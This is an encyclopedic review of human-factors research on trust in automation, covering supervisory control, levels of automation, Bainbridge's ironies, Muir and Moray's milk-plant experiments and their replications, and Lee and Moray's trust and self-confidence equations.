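# Trust in automation: how researchers have modelled it, from supervisory control to human-AI teams

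## Automation, supervisory control and the idea of trust

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how well people and equipment fit together. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later researchers have relied on heavily, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Examples include an autopilot, a controller that keeps a pump at a steady flow, and a program that detects when two aircraft are on a collision course. Research on trust began because people often did not use such machines as designers expected. Some crews failed to intervene as an automatic system carried them into an accident, and some operators refused equipment that would have helped them. Since the 1980s, engineers and psychologists have tried to explain much of both failings with one variable, how far the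 person trusts the machine.

### From controller to supervisor

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shaped much of the early thinking. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then built mathematical models of the whole loop from person to machine and back. In the third phase, computers began helping operators make decisions and carrying out those decisions.

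That third phase changed the job. A pilot flying by hand sees an error, corrects it and sees the result. Once a computer does the correcting, the pilot mostly tells it what to aim for and watches. Engineers call this supervisory control. A person sets goals for a system that otherwise runs itself, monitors it and sometimes overrides it. The name comes from an analogy with office life, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) spell out in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A manager gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. The simplest case in their report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, overriding the automatic closing.

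Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into five steps. In a nuclear power station, the operator plans what the computer should control and when to shut down, instructs the computer, monitors the result while adjusting targets, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from what happened. In an extreme emergency, the safety system inserts the boron rods and injects coolant automatically. The operators then handle the follow-up, and they manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. A normal shift therefore consists largely of monitoring, and operators intervene rarely and at difficult moments. They see and control the reactor through the computer, and they cannot keep track of everything the computer does.

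### Levels and types of automation

The best-known early answer to the question of how much a computer should do came from research on undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do varied work alone, so practical designs divided control between a person and a computer.

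T. L. Brooks, a student in the MIT laboratory, developed one such design. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered a grip, a half turn and a short pull. The computer then ran the cycle by itself. If the pull met more than a set force, which meant the nut was still on the thread, the arm went back for another turn. Otherwise, the arm stopped and the computer returned control to the operator. The operator could also take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

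Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possibilities on a scale of ten levels. At the bottom the person does the whole job, and at the top the computer decides whether to do it and whether to tell anyone. Sheridan has revised the list more than once. The version in Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, has nine steps:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It suggests many ways to do the task.
3. It ranks them.
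4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out that recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It chooses and acts, and always informs the person.
8. It chooses and acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It chooses and acts, and ignores the person.

The difference between levels five and six matters because a distracted operator who does nothing stops the action at level five but allows it at level six. From level seven upwards, the operator has no veto and can only choose whether to have the system switched on.

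A single scale of automation deals mainly with choosing and acting, and barely covers machines that gather or interpret information. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split automation into four types, each with its own range from low to high. In air traffic control, information acquisition would be the radar collecting positions, and information analysis would be a program projecting flight paths to find a conflict. Decision selection would be a recommendation to turn one aircraft left, and action implementation would be sending that instruction. A system can be highly automatic in the first two and leave the others to a human controller, which is roughly what they advised where a wrong decision could have very serious consequences. Some later researchers rejected levels as a guide to design, but the four types have remained more useful as terms for describing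 automation.

The type of automation also affects what a person can learn about it. An air traffic controller who ignores a conflict-detection program still sees its warnings, can compare them with the traffic, and may come to trust it. But an operator who switches off an automatic pump controller and runs the pump by hand can't see how the controller would have performed, unless the designers provide a display of what it would have commanded. Someone who gives up on it after one bad day therefore loses the evidence that might change their mind. Distrust of a control system may persist for this reason, even where experience could correct distrust of an advisory tool.

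### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought supervision was often harder work than control. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to get rid of them, but still leaves them every task he cannot work out how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching for faults and taking over when one appears.

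Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may be a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over because something is wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual at that moment.

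Operators of automated plants also lose knowledge, including knowledge of what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over after an alarm has had no such time to prepare. Bainbridge also relays a concern that, although the people monitoring the computers in her day were former manual operators, their successors would never have learned the skills.

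She also doubted that people could monitor automation well. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. She called the task "impossible", which is too strong, because people in such experiments detect fewer signals over time but still catch many. She argued that even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be corrected.

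Bainbridge's remedies included a period of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems whose failures are obvious. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get little practice on the job.

Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and some of her evidence is anecdote, but her argument has aged well. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, argues that the ironies she described remain unresolved. Janssen, Donker and colleagues, in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, note that users now include untrained people such as car drivers, who may lack the experience to cope when a system fails. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the idea to Bainbridge's own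 profession, arguing that its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation can also make a problem bigger.

The same paper hints that skill is not the only thing that matters. In a study by Arye Ephrath, a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. H. Wallace Sinaiko had found in 1972 that people let a computer do most of a task when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which is when they could have used the help most. Bainbridge took this as a sign that the operator's perception of the computer's abilities matters, but she did not develop the point.

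### Sheridan's missing variable

According to Lee and See, Sheridan argued as early as 1975 that trust might mediate relationships between people and automation, as it does between people. In 1980 he wrote a magazine article on how computer control alienates its users. As he summed it up in 2014, users often do not understand what the automation is doing or why, and "do not quite trust it", yet they sometimes expect it to know more than it does.

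Sheridan's 2014 example of the second fault is the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot, trying to descend faster, chose an autopilot mode that instead started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three people Sheridan mentions in the cockpit noticed the change, and the aircraft hit the sea wall. The accident report listed several causes, including reliance on automation, fatigue and workload, so the crash is hard to attribute to trust alone.

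The clearest early statement is a section of less than two pages in the 1984 report, which came out of a workshop of nine specialists in Florida the year before. (One of them, Neville Moray, later ran influential experiments on trust with his students.) Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that "the perception of trustworthiness" determines what operators do, however trustworthy the system actually is. If operators do not recognise that a system is sound, they spend extra time checking its lower-level functions. Beyond some point they prefer to do the job by hand, and may even be more efficient that way because the checking takes so much time.

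In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, a machine's reliability affects its use only through the operator's trust in it. Before this, a designer could suppose that a more reliable machine would get more use. Trust depends on what the operator can find out, especially in an emergency, such as whether the warning indicators can be trusted and whether an emergency system will work if it has to. Two things matter in the answers: whether the operator can predict the consequences of an action, and whether those consequences are desirable. A system that fails predictably is still easier to manage than one that surprises people.

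The account also has practical uses. Measuring an operator's trust would help to predict that operator's behaviour, and a consistent bias in trust would call for better diagnostics or training. With reasonable feedback, trust should become more appropriate over time. Sheridan and Hennessy did not assume that showing people more of a system's workings would make them trust it more. They expected beginners to be wary, but not always, and cite a 1982 study in which fairly new operators chose a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster themselves.

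Sheridan and Hennessy offered only a sketch, with no equations or experiments, and said that a theory of trust in supervisory control still had to be developed. They described trust loosely, as having many ingredients and being at least partly a matter of statistical confidence.

### Trust is not reliance

Researchers need to distinguish trusting a machine from using it, because trust cannot explain use if the two are identical. Lee and See do this with a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, which runs from belief to attitude to intention to behaviour. Suppose an operator has seen a pump controller hold the flow steady on twenty runs. The operator's belief is that the controller holds the flow steady. The resulting feeling that it will work on the next run is an attitude, the plan to leave it on is an intention, and leaving it on is behaviour.

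Lee and See place trust at the second step and define it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, the final step, is the behaviour of leaving a task to the automation or acting on its output. It depends on more than trust. An operator may trust a controller but lack the time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Another may have little trust in it but use it anyway because they are handling three alarms alone.

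Other researchers do not limit trust to an attitude. The most widely used definition of trust between people, from Roger Mayer and colleagues in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, goes further and defines trust as a propensity to accept vulnerability and nevertheless use the automation. Experimenters can conveniently measure this by actual use, for example by counting button presses. But by this measure, an operator who uses the automation only because of overload also counts as trusting it, so defining trust as an attitude is more useful for explaining behaviour.

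Sheridan separates trust from trustworthiness, which is how well the system can do what the person needs. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust above what the system's capability warrants, and distrust is trust below it. Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the terms misuse and disuse in 1997, and these describe behaviour rather than trust. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would help. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after at least a day off course because its crew did not step in when the automatic navigation system malfunctioned. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers.

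Calibration had a mathematical meaning before it became a common word in this field. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, used it for the correspondence between what a person or computer expects and the truth. One of his measures is relative entropy:

C = Σ q log(q/p)

Here q is the true probability of each possible state, p is the probability the person expects, and the sum runs over all the states. A perfect match gives zero, and larger values mean worse calibration. If a controller fails 5% of the time, an operator who expects failure 4% of the time scores about 0.002 bits, and one who expects it 1% of the time scores about 0.06. The measure is infinite for an operator who is certain that the controller never fails. Sheridan thought this made sense, because a person who gives a possibility no chance cannot learn of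 it from any amount of evidence if they reason by the rules of probability. The formula does not apply directly to trust, because a rating of seven out of ten for a pump controller is an attitude, not a probability.

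## Muir's model: trust between people applied to machines (1987 to 1996, and its replication)

Bonnie Muir, a student of Neville Moray's at the University of Toronto, produced the first detailed theory of the kind Sheridan and Hennessy had asked for. She outlined it in a 1987 article and ran experiments for her 1989 thesis, but published the full account only later, in a theoretical paper of her own in 1994 and a paper with Moray on the experiments in 1996.

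Muir combined two theories of trust between people, one from sociology about what trust consists of and one from psychology about how it grows. Lee and See point out that both treat trust as an expectation.

### The two borrowed theories

In *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983), the sociologist Bernard Barber divided trust into three expectations. The broadest, persistence, is the expectation that physical laws will keep holding, human life will go on, and people will stay more or less decent. Technical competence is the expectation that someone can do their job. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that someone will put another person's interests before their own when their position obliges them to. A patient about to have an operation needs the surgeon to be good at operating and to have recommended the operation for the patient's sake, not for the fee. A surgeon can meet either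 of these expectations without meeting the other.

In *Trust in close relationships* (1985), John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna proposed that trust between romantic partners begins with predictability, which comes from seeing someone behave consistently. A man whose girlfriend has rung every evening for a month expects her to ring tonight. Dependability comes next and is a judgement about the person rather than individual acts. After some occasions when she could have let him down but didn't, he concludes that she is reliable. Faith comes last and covers situations with no precedent, such as whether she would stay with him through a serious illness. Rempel and his colleagues described faith as an emotional security that lets people "go beyond the available evidence". They also remarked that dependability is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by trust, which matters for the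 later experiments.

### Muir's grid

Muir laid Barber's expectations down the side of a table and the stages from Rempel and colleagues along the top. Each cell then describes what a person expects at one stage of a relationship. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reproduces the whole table. (She wrote this thesis at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and is not the John Lee of Lee and See.) Three of its five rows go roughly as follows, with a pump in place of Muir's letter *j*:

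| Expectation | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (physical) | Events follow natural laws | Nature is lawful | Natural laws will not change |
| Technical competence | The pump's behaviour is predictable | The pump has a dependable nature | The pump will go on being dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The pump consistently behaves responsibly | The pump has a responsible nature | The pump will go on being responsible |

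The other two rows split persistence further, into the survival of human life and the decency of "humans and computers". Along each row, judgements further to the right rely less on what the operator has seen. An afternoon of readings can show that a pump is predictable. Calling it dependable means generalising from those readings to the whole machine, and faith concerns conditions in which the pump has not yet run.

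The idea of competence applies well to machines. Muir combined it with a scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who had divided human behaviour into practised skill, following rules, and reasoning from knowledge where no rule applies. An operator can therefore consider an automatic controller competent at routine adjustments and still doubt that it can handle an unfamiliar emergency.

Responsibility fits less well, because a pump has no interests of its own to put second to someone else's. Muir defined it as the expectation that human motives are reliable, which seems to refer to the pump's designers rather than the pump. The competence row is also odd, because a pump that always delivers 10% too much is perfectly predictable, but few people would call it competent.

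Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in the same order as trust between partners, from predictability to dependability to faith. Faith would depend on the two earlier stages and on whether the operator thought the software that set the machine's goals was appropriate and flexible. She and Moray expected competence to matter more than responsibility. Lee and See cite her 1987 article as a source for the idea of calibrated trust.

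### The milk plant

Muir and Moray tested the model with a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises raw milk. The milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve, which sorts it by temperature. In the version that Jieun Lee's group later rebuilt, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius passes into the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk is not yet pasteurised and returns to the main vat.

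The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible by controlling the heater and the pump. The heater is manual, so the operator sets the flow and temperature of the steam. In the pump's manual mode, the operator types in a target flow rate. In its automatic mode, a controller adjusts the pump to match the rate at which milk enters the plant. The two jobs affect each other because a faster flow gives the milk less time to warm up. In Lee's experiments, the plant also shut down if the operator let the main vat run dry.

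Operators could change the pump's mode whenever they liked, so the experimenters could record how long each operator used the automation and ask separately how much the operator trusted it.

Operators gave their ratings by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from "none at all" or "not at all" to "extremely high". In Lee's list of the questions, the one on predictability asked how far operators could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment. The dependability question was "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?", and the faith question was whether the pump would cope with other system states in future. Competence meant producing the flow rates that the operator requested. Responsibility meant doing the task the pump was designed for and maintaining the volume of milk in the system, which left out Barber's idea of putting someone else's interests first. The list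 has no question on persistence.

### What Muir and Moray found

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, reported two experiments. The operators in one were graduate students with experience of process control or thermodynamics, and those in the other were engineering graduate students. According to Lee's comparison of the studies, the sample was six men. The operators trained for seven sessions, had to reach a score of 80%, and could earn a bonus.

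The experimenters then introduced faults in the pump. In a control fault, the pump did not deliver the flow that the operator or the controller had requested. In a display fault, the screen showed the wrong flow rate. Either error could be constant or vary unpredictably. Operators trusted a sound pump most, a pump with a constant error less, and a pump with a variable error least, and the same order held for displays. According to Lee, they regained trust in a pump with a constant error once they had worked out how the error behaved. Muir's emphasis on predictability helps to explain this, because an operator who knows that a pump always runs 10% high can ask for less.

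Operators' trust fell at any sign of incompetence in the automation, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate automatic component in the same plant or to other plants.

Muir and Moray also found a high positive correlation between trust and use, with operators using automation they trusted and taking over by hand where they did not. Those who trusted the automation also monitored it less, which saves effort but is risky if the machine is faulty. Both results supported the idea that trust ratings could predict how people would share work with a machine. By Lee's figures, though, the pump was in automatic mode only about 12% of the time. The operators still scored 97%, so running the pump by hand evidently did little to lower their scores.

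Operators' ratings of competence explained their trust better than their ratings of responsibility did, as Muir and Moray had expected. The two ratings were highly correlated, and Muir and Moray concluded that both qualities contributed to trust.

### Faith first

The order in which trust developed was the surprise. To test it, Muir and Moray used a regression, a way of finding the weights that best predict one rating from others:

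trust = a + b₁ × predictability + b₂ × dependability + b₃ × faith

Muir and Moray used stepwise regression on ratings from different points in training and in the experiment. This method adds the rating that most improves the prediction of trust, then the next, and stops when the rest add too little. Faith predicted trust best at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. This is the reverse of the order expected if the stages from Rempel and colleagues applied to machines.

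A reasonable explanation is that an operator new to the plant has almost no evidence about the pump, so any trust they have must go beyond the evidence. Only later can they judge how consistent the pump is. Couples usually have some time to observe each other before much depends on their trust, but an operator may have to decide whether to use the automatic mode on the first day.

However, the method is weaker than the explanation. A regression of this kind compares operators at one moment and does not track how any operator's trust grows. Suppose that all the newcomers find the pump about equally predictable. Their ratings of predictability then cannot explain why some trust it more than others, even if predictability is the reason that any of them trust it. The best predictor of differences in trust may therefore not be what trust is based on. With six operators, one or two unusual people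 could also change which predictor is strongest.

Even so, the result became widely known. Researchers built questionnaires and theories partly on Muir's work, and her three stages appear in later models as performance, process and purpose. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment for more than twenty years.

### The replications

In *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, Lee, Yamani and Itoh (2018), researchers at Tsukuba and at Old Dominion University in Virginia, announced that they would rebuild the simulated plant. They predicted that faith would come first, as it had in 1996.

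Twelve male students at Tsukuba took part in the first study. They trained for 8 to 17 sessions and had to keep their score above 80% before moving on. Each then ran nine versions of the plant, which combined three kinds of control with three kinds of display. The pump delivered exactly what the operator asked for, 10% more, or an amount that varied randomly around the target with a standard deviation of 2%. The display was accurate, 10% too high, or randomly wrong. Operators did four runs on each version and filled in the questionnaire, translated into Japanese, after every run. Three operators failed to maintain the volume in the main vat and crashed the plant, so the analysis covers the other nine.

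The table shows how much of the variation in trust across operators each rating accounted for by itself, measured as R², which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Point in the study | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Plant without faults | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

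*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reported that dependability ranked highest every time. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome for *Trust in automation. Part II* as "failed".

The result on competence did not replicate either. Responsibility was the better predictor of trust in eight of the nine versions of the plant. Lee noticed that competence was the better predictor among the three operators who always ran the pump by hand, and responsibility among the three who always left it in automatic. That makes sense, because a person who types in a flow rate can see whether the pump delivers it, while a person who leaves the pump alone mostly sees whether the vat stays at the right level. But each group had only three people, and ratings of competence and responsibility correlated at 0.79 overall and at 0.97 in one version, so the students may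 hardly have distinguished between the two questions.

Lee's group next tested twelve engineering undergraduates, six of them women, in case a technical education explained the difference from 1996. These students trained less and did only one run on each version of the plant, and the analysis excluded two of them after crashes. Dependability again predicted trust best after the first use of automatic mode, after the first training session and on the plant without faults. After the last training session, faith was the best predictor. Lee suggests that faith may become more important than the other predictors once people feel that they understand the whole system, but its lead over predictability was too small to support a theory. Her Bayes factors, which show how strongly the data favour a model that includes a predictor over one that leaves it out, were 50 for faith, 45 for predictability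 and 8 for dependability.

Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, reported two experiments, the second with engineering students. They found dependability to be the best initial predictor in both. Lee's thesis draws on the same analysis for her engineering students, so a simple count of these papers' replications probably overstates how many are independent. Lee does mention an independent replication in the United States, which used the same questions and program and also favoured dependability.

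### A car instead of a pump

Lee also applied the model in a driving simulator, with 56 drivers aged 19 to 75. The simulated car steered, changed lanes and maintained speeds of up to 80 kilometres an hour on a motorway while the driver supervised. On the third of four drives, the car gave five seconds' notice on a bend and then handed over control. For half of the drivers the reason was sudden fog, which the system could not handle, and for the rest it was a malfunction. Half of each group had received a detailed explanation beforehand of when and why the car might hand over control.

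Neither the explanation nor the reason for the handover significantly affected trust ratings. Of the 56 drivers, 36 trusted the car less after the handover than before it, and 32 of those trusted it more again after a fourth drive without trouble. One failure followed by a good drive did little lasting damage to trust, but these were short drives in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt.

Dependability was usually the best predictor of trust here too, although faith was a better predictor at some points, including after the practice drive among drivers who had received less information. However, Lee's list of questions gives the same question for dependability and faith, namely how far the driver could count on the automation to do its job. This may be a copying error in the thesis, since the two ratings gave somewhat different results. If the drivers did answer the same question twice,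 the study cannot be used to distinguish dependability from faith.

### Why the results might differ

The samples were so small that chance is enough to explain the original order. With nine operators, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval around faith's R² of 0.45 after the first use of the automatic pump runs from about 0 to 0.85. For dependability's R² of 0.90, it runs from about 0.59 to 0.98. These intervals overlap, so even the clearer of the two results leaves some doubt. The six operators in 1996 would have given even wider intervals.

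In the later studies, dependability is repeatedly the strongest predictor of trust. This pattern probably comes from the wording of the questions, and chance does not explain it. Asking people how far they can count on a pump to do its job is very nearly asking how far they trust it, and Rempel and colleagues had said that dependability was close to the ordinary meaning of trust. The questions on predictability and faith are about something more specific. A strong correlation between answers to two versions of the same question is little evidence of where trust comes from. Lee recommends that designers tell people how well a system completes its task, so that they can come to depend on it. That may be good advice, but these regressions give it little support.

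Lee also considers culture, citing research by Toshio and Midori Yamagishi, who found that trust among Japanese people is generally lower than among Americans and depends more on networks of committed relationships. The original experiments took place in Canada, so culture could explain why the result in Japan was different. But the American replication produced the same result as the Japanese one, which counts against that explanation.

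She prefers a historical explanation, that few people in the 1980s had much to do with automation, whereas by 2018 it was everywhere, so a newcomer no longer needed a leap of faith. In support, she points out that students in the first Tsukuba study left the pump in automatic 64% of the time, against 12% in 1996. But the engineering students, who belonged to the same generation, did so only 27% of the time, which weakens the evidence for a general change of habit. These averages also depend heavily on a few people, because several operators never left one mode.

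The studies differed in other ways too. Unlike Muir and Moray, Lee did not pay a bonus. She was also missing some of the original settings and chose a starting flow of 20 litres a second, whereas a picture of the original plant shows 80. A 10% error is smaller in absolute terms at a lower flow, which she thinks may have hidden the faults. Nine of her first twelve operators knew that something was wrong but could not say how faults in the display differed from faults in control. Researchers cannot now test operators as they were in 1989, so the historical explanation will remain a guess.

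### Trust, faults and use

One of the 1996 findings did hold up in part. Muir and Moray had seen trust fall at signs of incompetence that did not harm the plant's output, and something similar happened at Tsukuba. In both plant studies, a display with random errors significantly lowered trust but had no significant effect on scores. A pump that always delivered 10% too much lowered scores from about 95% to 91% in the first study and from about 90% to 84% in the second, but had no significant effect on overall trust. Operators were reacting to what they could see on the screen, and their trust was poorly calibrated because they mostly failed to notice the fault that lost them milk.

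The link between trust and use was weaker than in 1996. In the first Tsukuba study, trust correlated at 0.31 with the share of time in automatic mode, and at −0.48 with the number of manual adjustments. Among the engineering students, the correlation with automatic use was 0.09, which is hard to tell from zero. Those figures pool many ratings from nine or ten people, some of whom stuck to one mode whatever the pump did, so they are rough. (Lee did not measure monitoring.)

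The engineering students are harder to explain with a theory in which trust decides use. On average, they rated their trust in the pump at 79 out of 100. After first trying automatic mode, ten of the eleven students Lee asked said they would like to use it, but six of the eleven ran the pump by hand in the experiment itself. They did not greatly distrust the controller, but by then they had practised and become more confident in running the pump themselves.

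## Lee and Moray's equations for trust and self-confidence (1992 to 1994)

An operator can trust a pump controller and still run the pump by hand, if they trust their own skill more. John Lee, who later co-wrote the Lee and See review, and Neville Moray put this comparison into an equation in 1994. In 1992 they had published an equation for trust itself, in which trust on one run of a plant depends partly on trust on the previous run. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee's 1992 dissertation at the University of Illinois, reports four experiments on these questions.

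### Trust with a history

Lee and Moray studied how trust changed from one trial to the next, whereas Muir had looked at which beliefs went with trust at a given point. They used a version of the milk plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which operators could set to automatic or manual. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), operators in the 1992 experiment did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. Pump faults appeared at trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed.

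The coefficients of the resulting equation appear in a US Air Force report, Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*. With the products multiplied out, and with the error term that Dekarske and colleagues include, it is:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, on a scale from 1 to 10, and T(t−1) is trust on the previous trial. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the pump fault, which is 0 when there is no fault and 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the average error is 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. The last term, a(t), is the part of trust that the other terms don't explain. The equation is an autoregressive moving average vector (ARMAV) model, which predicts a series from its own past values and from the present and past values of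 other series.

The first coefficient, published as 0.570, represents the inertia of trust, meaning that 57% of any disturbance carries over to the next trial. A one-off drop of 20 points on a 100-point scale would shrink to 11.4 points after one trial, 6.5 after two and 3.7 after three. Each trial lasted six minutes, so about a tenth of the drop would remain after four trials, or 24 minutes. Moray told Raeth and Reising that including trials two or three steps back did not improve the fit, which is why the equation goes back only one.

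### Faults that pass and faults that stay

According to the equation, trust changes differently over time when a fault lasts one trial than when it continues. The table shows how far trust falls below its starting level, calculated from the published coefficients and the largest fault size. In the last column, the plant's output also drops by 40 percentage points for two trials before the operator finds a way to restore it.

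| Trial since the fault began | One-trial fault, output steady | Continuing fault, output steady | Continuing fault, output drops and recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

After a temporary fault, trust recovers faster than it would with inertia alone, because the positive coefficient on the previous trial's fault restores some of the lost trust. In the last column, trust regains more than two points while the pump is still broken. An operator who learns to work around a bad pump brings output back up, and trust rises with it.

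Muir and Moray's operators had also regained trust in a pump with a constant error once they understood it. The 1992 equation has no term for understanding, so in it a fault of a given size lowers trust by the same amount whether or not the operator understands it. While a fault continues, trust can recover only through performance.

The equation also doesn't keep trust on the ten-point scale. If the pump has no fault and output stays at 90%, trust settles at about 10.3. The fault codes are uneven, so the step from 15% to 20% lowers trust as much as the step from 20% to 30%. Dekarske and colleagues point out that the instructions told operators they would "assess the plant's performance" on four criteria, one of which was trust. That wording may have led operators to rate the plant's output instead of their trust.

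A single coefficient for performance also means that equal rises and falls in performance change trust by the same amount. Yang and colleagues found instead that wrong recommendations from an automated aid lowered trust more than right ones raised it. They gave 75 people 40 trials of a picture-recognition task. On each trial, a person chose a picture from memory, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final choice was also wrong. A right recommendation raised trust more when the person's first choice had been wrong, so people were partly judging the aid against their own performance.

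The idea that current trust depends on past trust has reasonably good support. In an online experiment by Dekarske and colleagues, 80 people searched a grid for odd circles alongside an automated searcher, which reported 20%, 50% or all of the circles it had found. The searcher's capability changed from trial to trial for one group and stayed fixed within each block of 21 trials for the other. In the first group, a model with time-series terms predicted trust better than an ordinary regression on the searcher's characteristics. When the researchers tested each group's model on the other group, the improvement in predicting the next rating was moderate.

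### Trust minus self-confidence

The 1994 equation predicts behaviour. In Raeth and Reising's notation, slightly simplified, it is:

U(t) = φ U(t−1) + A₁ [T(t) − S(t)] + A₂ B + A₃ a(t)

U(t) is the percentage of the work that the operator gives to the automatic controller on trial t. T is trust in the controller, S is self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand, and B is the operator's bias for or against automation in general. The error term is a(t) again. The weight φ (phi) measures how much use carries over from the previous trial, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the weights of the other terms.

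Suppose, with invented weights, that φ is 0.6, A₁ is 0.5 and the operator's bias adds a constant 20 points. An operator who used the controller 70% of the time on the last trial, and now rates trust at 60 and self-confidence at 80, would use it 52% of the time on this trial (42 − 10 + 20). Even if the controller and the ratings then stay the same, the operator gradually shifts towards manual control, with use falling to 41%, then 35%, and eventually settling at 25%.

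This fits the behaviour of the engineering students at Tsukuba, who often ran the pump by hand although they trusted its controller. The equation also gives designers a reason to consider operators' self-confidence as well as their trust. An operator may neglect a good controller because they underrate it or because they overrate their own skill, and demonstrating the controller's reliability addresses only the first problem.

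Moray, Inagaki and Itoh found in 2000 that an automatic system's reliability affected operators' trust in it but not their confidence in themselves. This is some evidence that self-confidence does not simply mirror trust. If it did, it would add little to the theory.

In the second experiment, Lee fitted a model of this kind to operators' use of all three automatic controllers. Trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance, depending on the controller. In the third experiment, which repeated the second with different faults, the model again described how operators used the automation, and the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation. Without that correspondence, a bias estimated from someone's behaviour could be just a label for whatever the model had failed to explain about that person.

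In the fourth experiment, Lee examined what information operators used and found that they monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Muir and Moray had reported the same link. Lee also found that performance tended to be poor when operators looked at information in certain sequences.

### What a good fit shows

A fit of 60.9% to 86.5% is high for research on human behaviour, and the replication under new faults is good evidence that the pattern was not specific to one set of conditions. But these figures measure the fit of the whole equation, and two of its terms would produce a good fit almost regardless of whether the equation is right about trust.

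The model also includes terms for previous use and individual bias. An operator who leaves the heater on automatic all afternoon is easy to predict from the trial before, without knowing anything about trust. The individual bias term absorbs steady differences between people. The overall percentage of variance explained therefore doesn't show how much trust minus self-confidence contributes. Measuring that would require comparing the model's fit with and without that term.

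The timing of the ratings is a further difficulty. Operators in the 1992 experiment rated their trust after each trial, and the 1994 equation relates use of the automation on a trial to trust and self-confidence on the same trial. If the ratings again came afterwards, running the pump by hand might have raised operators' self-confidence, and the equation would fit just as well as if self-confidence had led them to choose manual control.

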